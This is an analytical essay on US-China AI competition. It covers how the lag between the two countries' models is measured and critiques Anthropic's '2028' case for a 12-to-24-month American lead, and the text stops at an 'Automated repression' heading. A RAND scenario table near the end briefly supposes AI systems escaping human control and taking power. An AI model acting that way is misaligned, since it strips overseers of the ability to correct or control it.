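# How US-China AI competition could end badly, and what a narrow US lead would change

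## How far ahead the United States is, and how the gap is measured

The United States and China are the only countries whose companies build AI models near the frontier, meaning models among the most capable at a given time. Some people who study the rivalry fear that an authoritarian state will get the strongest systems first and use them for repression, or to write the rules for everyone else. Others fear that the two sides will neglect safety, stumble into a war, or leave too much power with whoever is ahead. Nearly all of these arguments depend on the lag between a US model reaching a level of capability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put that lag between four and nine months.

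### The companies, the chips and the two governments

Three American companies have led in AI models: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and SpaceXAI also compete. China has no fixed leading group. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts the three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. DeepSeek was the first of these to become famous, when its cheap R1 model set off a fall of about $1 trillion in US technology stocks in early 2025. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) lists the Chinese models that mattered most in 2026: DeepSeek's V4 in April, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, and in July both Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. So in any estimate of the gap, "China" means whichever of these companies was ahead that month.

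Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the numbers set during training) and run or modify the models on their own machines. The strongest American models are closed, and customers can use them only through services the developers control.

Both sides need compute, the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that most developers want. China's Huawei makes rival chips, but according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the software around Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. Often they can't, because US and allied export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and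 the machines that make them. These controls have kept the best hardware out of reach, at least officially. Some Chinese companies smuggle chips, and others rent them in overseas data centres, a route that Washington began to restrict in November 2026.

A second way around the shortage is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can copy much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The US government accuses Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, and OpenAI and Anthropic now try to block it.

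The two governments steer their companies differently. Washington mostly tries to limit what China can buy. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Beijing presses Chinese labs to buy domestic chips, even when their engineers prefer Nvidia's. Dan Wang, who writes on China's economy, says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the heads of these labs cannot forget what happened to Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder, after the state cracked down on technology entrepreneurs in 2020. China's leaders want faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but they are nervous about the results. In September 2026 the state security minister warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political and ideological security.

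### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A single benchmark is a poor measure of a model's overall ability because it covers only a narrow skill, and an easy one stops distinguishing good models once they all score 95%. To address this, Epoch combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), explains clearly how the index works.

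The index starts from a large table of scores, models down one side and benchmarks along the other, with plenty of blanks, since no model has taken every test. Each benchmark then gets two numbers. Its difficulty is the capability a model would need to score 50%. Its slope describes how sharply scores rise around that point. Each model gets a single number, its capability. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

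σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A computer adjusts all the numbers together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark should count, and a strong result on a hard test raises a model's number even if it never sat the easy ones.

Comparing release dates converts these scores into a lag in months. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI's table gives it a capability of 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, falls just short of that at 150.0, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, passes it at 153.5. The lag is therefore five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, or more than eight counting from GPT-5. The United States reached 151.6 somewhere between those two releases, but the exact date is unknown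 because capability jumps with each new model. To get around this, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. But a trend line hides any sudden break from the trend, which is what people argue about when a surprising model appears.

Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI the same week. An average over several years is more reliable than any single score. By Epoch's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

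A newer Epoch figure looks smaller. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch puts the average gap at 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The number of points gained per month varies, so a short lag can still be a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply.

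All of these lags are backward-looking, meaning that they measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is today. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, and it is usually longer. For Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, scaling01 projected that the Chinese trend would catch up in March 2027. That is a forward-looking lag of 11 months, at a time when the backward-looking lag was about six.

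CAISI uses a close relative of Epoch's method, borrowed from the statistics of school exams. Treat each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ).

If an AI model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. The method has no slope, which makes it simpler than Epoch's, and it uses results on individual tasks rather than whole-benchmark scores. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted this statistical model to 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and kept each AI model's working budget constant. It then rescaled the results so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of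 solving a given task.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1260. On that scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are twelve to fourteen times V4's. Among American models, V4 most resembled GPT-5, which was about eight months old at the time, so CAISI put the gap at eight months.

### Public tests and held-out ones

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both roughly two months old. That suggests a US lead of about two months rather than eight. The scores that CAISI published make the reason for the discrepancy fairly clear.

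| Test | Who can see the tasks | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Held out | 44% | 60% | 78% |
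| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | Held out | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 looks nearly equal on the first three tests but falls far behind on the last two, which developers cannot see or train on. One possible explanation is that Chinese developers tune their models to the public tests, either deliberately or by training on similar data. The hacking puzzles complicate that explanation, since they are public and V4 still does badly on them. Difficulty also matters, because a test on which every strong model scores above 90% leaves little room for a gap to show.

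CAISI repeated the exercise in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both much newer than GPT-5.2. On the held-out PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

On this question, CAISI's procedure deserves more weight than the developers' reports, even though CAISI is part of a government that wants to win. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". But CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw V4's results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch, a private group, used a different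 method and reached an estimate in the same range, which also supports CAISI's result.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

The argument over how to measure the gap peaked in mid-July 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model to date. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Its main evidence came from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. K3 ranked first for building web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the general text ranking, it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

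Votes of this kind show which models people prefer for everyday work, and those models will find customers. But most visitors ask questions that several models can answer well, so they vote on style and polish, and the results are a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks. Moonshot itself was more cautious than the headline, saying that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

Moonshot's own test results had similar limits. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools), and none tested serious mathematics, long documents or hacking. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary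 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 also fell well short of the best American models in hacking.

The same blogger then calculated the lag from two different indexes. On the one run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or 2.9 months on the trend lines. Epoch had not yet scored K3 on its own index, so the blogger worked out a preliminary score from published test results, which put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 on trend. The two indexes give estimates that differ by three months or more. The Artificial Analysis index uses hand-chosen weights that give 58% of the score to agentic tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models are strongest. It is a decent guide to everyday usefulness, but Epoch's index seems better for measuring general capability.

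In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six. He quoted the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, was about eight months behind. He thought the later phases looked closer to the frontier, partly because Moonshot had distilled Claude. He also noted that a preliminary, unofficial score for K3 on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If that score is right, K3 was a good model that arrived on schedule, and the open question is why it surprised people.

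Part of the explanation is the timing of Chinese releases. The measured gap grows by a day for each day without one, then drops when one comes, and people mistake the drop for a trend. K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By the middle of September it was ninth, ABC News reported, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

### Percentages

Many news stories give the gap as a percentage, and these figures are the hardest to use. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI put the US lead at 2.7% in March 2026. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%,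 which it called the lowest on record.

These figures don't form a single trend, since a gap of 2.7% in March cannot shrink to a record low of 6% in June. They come from different scales, and each percentage depends on where its scale puts zero. In two comparisons from April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was 4% below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's scale, while DeepSeek V4 was 37% below the same model on CAISI's. Converted to months, the lags were much closer, at about five and eight. Bloomberg's series does suggest that the gap narrowed over the first half of 2026, as do findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarised in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). On narrow hacking tasks, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind closed ones through most of 2025, whereas GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 were four to seven months behind. The lag was somewhat greater on longer tasks.

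### Models that nobody outside has tested

Every figure so far compares released models, not the ones labs have in-house. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. American companies also test for safety more thoroughly before release than Chinese ones do, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true gap. In July the same author guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back much stronger models because the legal position on releasing them was unclear. K3 fell in the rankings over the following two months, which fits that guess.

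Chinese labs must have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those, but Chinese labs have tended to release models quickly. The gap between the two countries' best internal models is therefore probably wider than the gap between their public ones, perhaps by a month or two. Nobody outside the companies can check this.

### Chips, power and use

The gap in hardware is far larger than the gap in models. Wang puts American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on China's own chips, Huawei's Ascend series, and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Its computing power equals that of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch expects this to grow to 141,000 by early 2028.

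China's domestic production will not close the hardware gap soon. The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total output at some 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028. These ratios are much larger than Wang's figure of seven because they compare new production from two companies, while his covers everything each country already has, and China's stock includes many Nvidia chips. Imports could therefore narrow the gap faster than Huawei's production can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates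 that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

China's advantage is electricity. By Wang's figures, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. Wang used to think this advantage would prevail in the long run, but he has changed his mind, mainly because the compute gap keeps widening and he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

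China has stayed within nine months of the United States with a seventh of the compute, partly because following takes fewer resources than leading when the leader has already shown which directions work. Distillation also helps, though no outsider knows how much, and Chinese engineers have become good at getting more out of each chip. But a lag measured in months leaves out much of the advantage of having more compute. Two countries could have equally capable models and still be far apart if one can run many more copies of its model, and run them faster.

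The lag in months also does not measure diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first demonstration into wide use in an economy or an army, and the evidence on diffusion is patchier. Wang thinks China has the better coordinated effort to use AI across its economy, and he cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Chinese models are also sometimes cheaper. DeepSeek V4 cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven CAISI benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. Still, a strong open model does not automatically spread. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025, but CAISI found that a month later it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age.

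### The present position

The latest evidence points towards a slightly wider gap. On 12 November 2026, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Two weeks later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai was late with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. It said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027, and that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The report's claims about both companies come from unnamed people, and Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week. If major Chinese releases do become less frequent, the measured gap will have more time to grow before each new model narrows it.

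The evidence best supports a US lead of four to nine months in the general capability of released models between July and November 2026, with six or seven months the most defensible single figure. The lower estimates come from the days just after a Chinese release, and the one- to three-month figures come from an index weighted towards everyday coding and office work. The US lead is already narrow if that means less than about a year.

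## The argument that democracies must lead, premise by premise

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, makes the fullest case that a lead of this size is too small. It describes two versions of the year 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived. That means AI able to do most intellectual work at or above expert level, with effects on the scale of an industrial revolution. Anthropic calls this a "country of geniuses in a data center".

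### Two versions of 2028

In the scenario Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away. Washington has closed the gaps in its export controls, Chinese chipmakers are still years behind, and every frontier lab is American. When one of these labs releases a model that is as big an advance as Mythos Preview was in April 2026, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. American businesses and most of the world have adopted AI quickly, which leaves Chinese firms selling to a narrow group of autocracies. Defenders in the United States and allied countries use the best models to find and fix holes in their own networks. Anthropic also expects the lead to reinforce itself. Allies and talented researchers join the stronger side, which enlarges its market and the coalition that sets the rules, and Washington gains leverage to make Beijing cooperate on AI governance.

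In the bad version, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are slightly less capable than American ones, but Beijing has deployed them faster across its economy and armed forces under a national programme called AI+, and the balance of power still shifts in China's favour. Chinese military hackers have broken into more of the critical infrastructure of the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, with older chips and cheap second-tier models. China can spare those chips because its companies use American ones bought under licence, smuggled or rented abroad.

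In the paper's bad scenario, Chinese models are "only a few months behind". Anthropic puts the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months", so the gap it warns about is close to the one it already reports. The accompanying announcement is more alarming because it mentions Chinese firms "even overtaking America", which doesn't happen in the scenario.

To reach the better outcome, Anthropic asks Washington to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten the rules on chipmaking machines and their servicing. The House had passed a bill on foreign data centres in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not. Anthropic also wants a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal, penalties for the labs behind them, and help for American labs to share information about them. Finally, it wants the government to keep promoting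 American AI abroad, so that other countries build on American hardware and models before Chinese suppliers establish themselves there.

### The seller's interest

Anthropic sells frontier models and would gain from all of these policies. Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, a ban on distillation protects its product from cheap copies, and export promotion brings it customers. The timing also suited a lobbying effort. The paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*). The company was pressing for tighter controls again in July (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

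Chinese state media make the same point more bluntly, as in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Beijing also has an interest here, since it wants the chips. Anthropic notes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, while executives at Chinese labs complain that they are short of computing power.

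A commercial motive is a reason to look hard at the claims that rest mainly on the company's own judgement, such as when transformative AI will arrive and how large a lead is attainable, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, scrutinised those claims about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He had expected more debate, and suggested that one reason for its absence was that many of the people best able to criticise the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to.

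### The argument in six steps

Anthropic doesn't set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Transformative AI will arrive by about 2028.
2. The country that builds it will shape the rules for its use.
3. New capabilities will reach armies and police within weeks.
4. A China near parity in models would gain more from them than the United States, because it would adopt them faster and more widely.
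5. Action now can secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.
6. The United States and its allies would use that lead well.

Washington should therefore act now. But there is no hurry if transformative AI is 20 years away or armies take decades to absorb it, and little point in acting if the policies can't produce such a lead or the leader would misuse it.

### Transformative AI by 2028

Ding first objects that the forecast keeps moving. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. A year later he thought it could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. By May the company's date was 2028. Ding compares artificial general intelligence to a basketball prospect who was "always two years away from being two years away", and says he has heard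 the two-year forecast since he began working on AI governance in 2017.

The joke exaggerates how far the forecast slipped. Amodei's original range ran to the end of 2027, and the paper describes a world in 2028 where the technology already exists, so the forecast moved by a year at most in 16 months. The models have also kept improving. Anthropic reports that with Mythos Preview, the developers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By September, Amodei was worried that progress was too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. He would be unlikely to write that if his only aim were to sell models.

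So 2028 is early enough, and plausible enough, to plan for, but the policies also have to make sense if the forecast is wrong. Ding points out that export controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips and to build supply chains that future controls can't reach. Those drawbacks take years to appear. They hardly matter if AI changes the balance of power in 2028, but if that takes until the late 2030s, the United States could face them in full and gain little from the controls.

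### Whether the builder writes the rules

Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules and norms for everyone. The internet is the obvious precedent, and people draw opposite lessons from it. Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, find it encouraging. Their 2025 paper, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, notes that the United States developed the internet, spread it among its allies first, and took a leading role in governing it that outlasted its technical monopoly.

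Ding quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, whose reading is less favorable to this argument. American officials once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. Yoo and Mueller see no better reason to expect Chinese-built networks to make other governments authoritarian, unless those governments were already heading that way. Both readings can be right, because the country that built the internet gained a large say in how it works but little say in how other countries are run. Anthropic's argument depends on the country that builds AI having both kinds of influence.

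It is also hard to say whether a given AI product is American or Chinese. Perplexity, an American AI search company, offers its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1, another Chinese model, that it had retrained to remove political censorship.

Anthropic can answer that it never relied on capability alone. It lists global sales as a separate front of the competition, where a country with cheap, adequate models could win even if its best models trail. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress in April that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, even though Chinese labs were still several months behind. But if a follower can gain influence with cheap, open models, a longer lead at the frontier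 won't necessarily stop it.

### Weeks or decades

The paper's boldest claim is about speed. Anthropic writes that when a model becomes better at autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the regime that controls it can deploy it in "weeks, not years". Ding checked the citation and found a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have overstated the role of AI in the drones used there.

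Ding's main objection comes from history. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which eventually find uses almost everywhere. They spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to change armies, and it did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through eye-catching weapons.

Ding thinks AI will run into the same delays, and he cites an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. Their main job also changed from writing code to designing the environments and feedback loops in which AI agents wrote it. If three software engineers at an AI company had to change how they worked this much, an army will need much longer to adapt.

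The best reply is that AI could do part of the work of installing itself. With electricity, people had to work out how to redesign each factory to use electric motors. An AI system that does expert work could rewrite an organisation's old software, test the new version, train the staff and help to build the next AI system. That would shorten the human stage that made earlier technologies slow to spread. Ding concedes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, might make this technology different. One of his readers complained, fairly, that he gave the possibility a single sentence. The OpenAI story supports the reader about as well as it supports Ding, since three people changed their whole way of working during one project.

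Still, self-improvement would mainly speed up the development of better models. An army then has to buy them, connect them to its weapons and persuade its officers to trust them, and nobody has shown that those steps would speed up at the same rate.

How quickly a state could exploit a new AI capability depends on the use. A hacking unit needs only a model, some chips and a target, so it could plausibly do so within weeks. China's rules on reporting software flaws might also give the state early access to those that a model like Mythos finds, although Ding notes that the rules are vague about who has to report. Police and censors already run automated systems, so they might switch to a better model fairly quickly. Drone fleets would take longer because they need factories, as would new ways of fighting, which need years of training. Anthropic is probably right about hacking and may be right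 about surveillance. For most of what an army does, Ding's history is the better guide, unless AI turns out to be very good at reforming bureaucracies.

### Who would adopt faster

Anthropic worries that Beijing could make up for weaker models by using them more widely. Amodei went further in January 2025, when he wrote that even at parity China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses. Ding thinks they have this backwards, because China is weak at adopting technology. It has cloud computing giants such as Alibaba Cloud, but Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud services. In a forthcoming paper, he compares how efficiently the two countries share technologies, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry, and finds China well behind.

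On the military side, however, defence specialists Kahl and Mitre argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that China has a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into weapons, because its policy of civil-military fusion obliges civilian industry to serve the armed forces. The Pentagon, meanwhile, buys slowly and gets no early access to the newest models. Kahl and Mitre also think American companies have fallen behind in physical industry. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and some of its factories run around the clock with no human workers.

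On civil-military fusion, Ding's evidence seems stronger, since he tried to measure the results of a policy that Kahl and Mitre mostly take at face value. The cloud figure is weaker evidence about AI use. Many companies use AI through the cloud, so low cloud use is a handicap, but a Chinese manufacturer can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. Chan describes the Chinese government as caring more about getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services than about building a general intelligence. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But China doesn't seem to lead in every area of physical AI, since most observers regard Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving. China may well adopt AI faster in manufacturing and slower in offices, and it's unclear which would matter more for national power.

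This part of the argument also conflicts with the claim that new capabilities reach armies within weeks. If every army adopts them that quickly, China can't gain much by adopting them faster. Anthropic could reconcile the two by showing that China's army would take weeks while America's would take years. But Ding thinks the US military probably leads the world in using private technology firms to adopt cloud computing, which makes so large a difference hard to believe.

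### Whether policy can produce a lead of 12 to 24 months

The strongest evidence for Anthropic's position here is about hardware. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply an even larger gap, though one that narrows somewhat by 2028. Either way, China can't make enough chips at home by then. Anthropic adds that an advantage in compute compounds, because a lab with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models then help to build their successors.

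Chan agrees that the controls have slowed Chinese labs but doubts that closing the loopholes would stop their progress. He told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese researchers publish real innovations of their own. He also thinks the controls have sped up the growth of China's chip industry. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, but by 2025 domestic chips had 41%. Chinese chipmakers hope to raise their output of advanced wafers (the silicon discs they cut into chips) from 20,000 a year to 100,000 within one or two years.

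Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls and has achieved little at the leading edge. Anthropic's argument is stronger than Chan's for the period up to 2028, and Chan himself expects most of the acceleration in the medium and long term. His warning is more persuasive for the 2030s.

Anthropic does not calculate how many months the policies would add to the American lead, but a rough calculation shows how much Chinese labs would have to slow down. Suppose the best Chinese model in May 2026 was seven months behind, level with the American frontier of October 2025. For the lag to reach 12 months in January 2028, Chinese labs would by then have to be at the American level of January 2027. They would have covered 15 months of American progress in 20 months, or three-quarters of the American pace. For a lag of 24 months, they would have to be at the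 American level of January 2026, having covered only three months of progress in 20, or 15% of the American pace. If the deadline is December 2028 instead, the required paces are 84% for a 12-month lag and 45% for a 24-month lag.

The lower end of Anthropic's range therefore looks attainable if enforcement is good. Reports in November 2026 that chip shortages were delaying Chinese releases support this. The upper end would require Chinese progress to fall to less than half the American rate, even with the later deadline. That could happen if AI speeds up American research and Chinese labs lack the chips to do the same, but the lead would then depend on recursive self-improvement at least as much as on export controls.

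### Whether the leader would use it well

Anthropic expects a large lead to give democracies bargaining power over Beijing and time to write rules, and to relieve the pressure on companies to release models before testing them properly. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. In the most favourable of the RAND futures with a single leader, Pavel and colleagues also have to assume that developers work out how to keep the AI doing what people intend, and that government and companies find ways to manage the social disruption.

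In September 2026 Amodei called for a global slowdown that would need China's cooperation, while asking the United States to keep restricting China's chips. The next day, President Trump played down the idea of slowing, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). This is some evidence of how Washington thinks about its lead, and it isn't encouraging for Anthropic. A government that holds this view will probably use extra months of lead to get further ahead.

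The same report quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side if Washington is also cutting off its supply of chips. Ding argues that one promising way to verify an AI agreement is to build monitoring into the chips themselves, and that China has less reason to accept this if it is shut out of American chips. He allows that the controls might be worth this drawback, but he wants Anthropic to acknowledge it.

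Defenders of the paper can still argue that the United States need not be wise with its power, as long as elections, courts and a free press restrain it better than anything restrains the Chinese Communist Party. This argument is persuasive on repression, given what the Chinese state has already done with surveillance in Xinjiang. It is less persuasive on safety, because American labs also race one another and would keep doing so even if China were two years behind.

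### More than two outcomes

Anthropic presents its scenarios as hypothetical illustrations, so it would be unfair to read them as the only outcomes it thinks possible. It also rejects the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line. But it still describes a contest in which either democracies or authoritarian regimes end up shaping the values of an AI-enabled world, and Ding calls this a false choice.

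Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, offers a third possibility in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He describes four areas of competition: the best models, the computing infrastructure, the worldwide spread of each country's technology and standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. Leading in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others, so he expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity. The United States, with about 70% of the world's AI compute against China's 10%, would lead in frontier models and the services built on them. China would spread slightly less advanced but cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines. Kahl thinks Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China made this outcome more likely.

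The facts in Kahl's picture are similar to those in Anthropic's bad scenario. In both, Chinese models are slightly behind, but China has strong industrial adoption of AI and cheap exports to much of the world. Anthropic calls this an authoritarian triumph, whereas Kahl sees a long competition that neither side wins and thinks Washington should also work with Beijing on the dangers they share.

In the broader RAND study, Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 AI researchers, foreign-policy thinkers and former policymakers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can. They sorted possible futures by how many actors lead AGI development and who gains power from it.

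| Who gains power | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: many countries build AGI, but the US and its allies adopt it faster | *The New '90s*: US companies and government work closely together, and rivals are more than a year behind |
| US adversaries | *Cold War 2*: China draws level with the US, and the risk of war rises | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits centralised rule, and China exports surveillance systems |
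| Neither side | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and states lose power to companies, criminals and other groups | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems escape human control and take power |
| Nobody, because development stops or slows | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers quietly evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears falling behind for good and risks a war |

Anthropic's good scenario is closest to *The New '90s*, and its bad one to *Cold War 2*. The RAND team chose all eight of its futures for the size of their effects and says they are not predictions, so the other six don't show that Anthropic picked the wrong pair. But some of them matter for the policies Anthropic wants. In *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, the danger begins with a growing American lead, and in *The AGI Coup*, it makes little difference which country was ahead.

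The experts RAND interviewed were generally reluctant to think of the outcome as the United States winning or losing. Pavel and colleagues also raise but don't settle the question of whether technical leadership brings geopolitical advantage at all. They write that a fast follower might get enough of AI's benefits without ever being first, though a follower without enough compute might never catch up.

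## Automated repression

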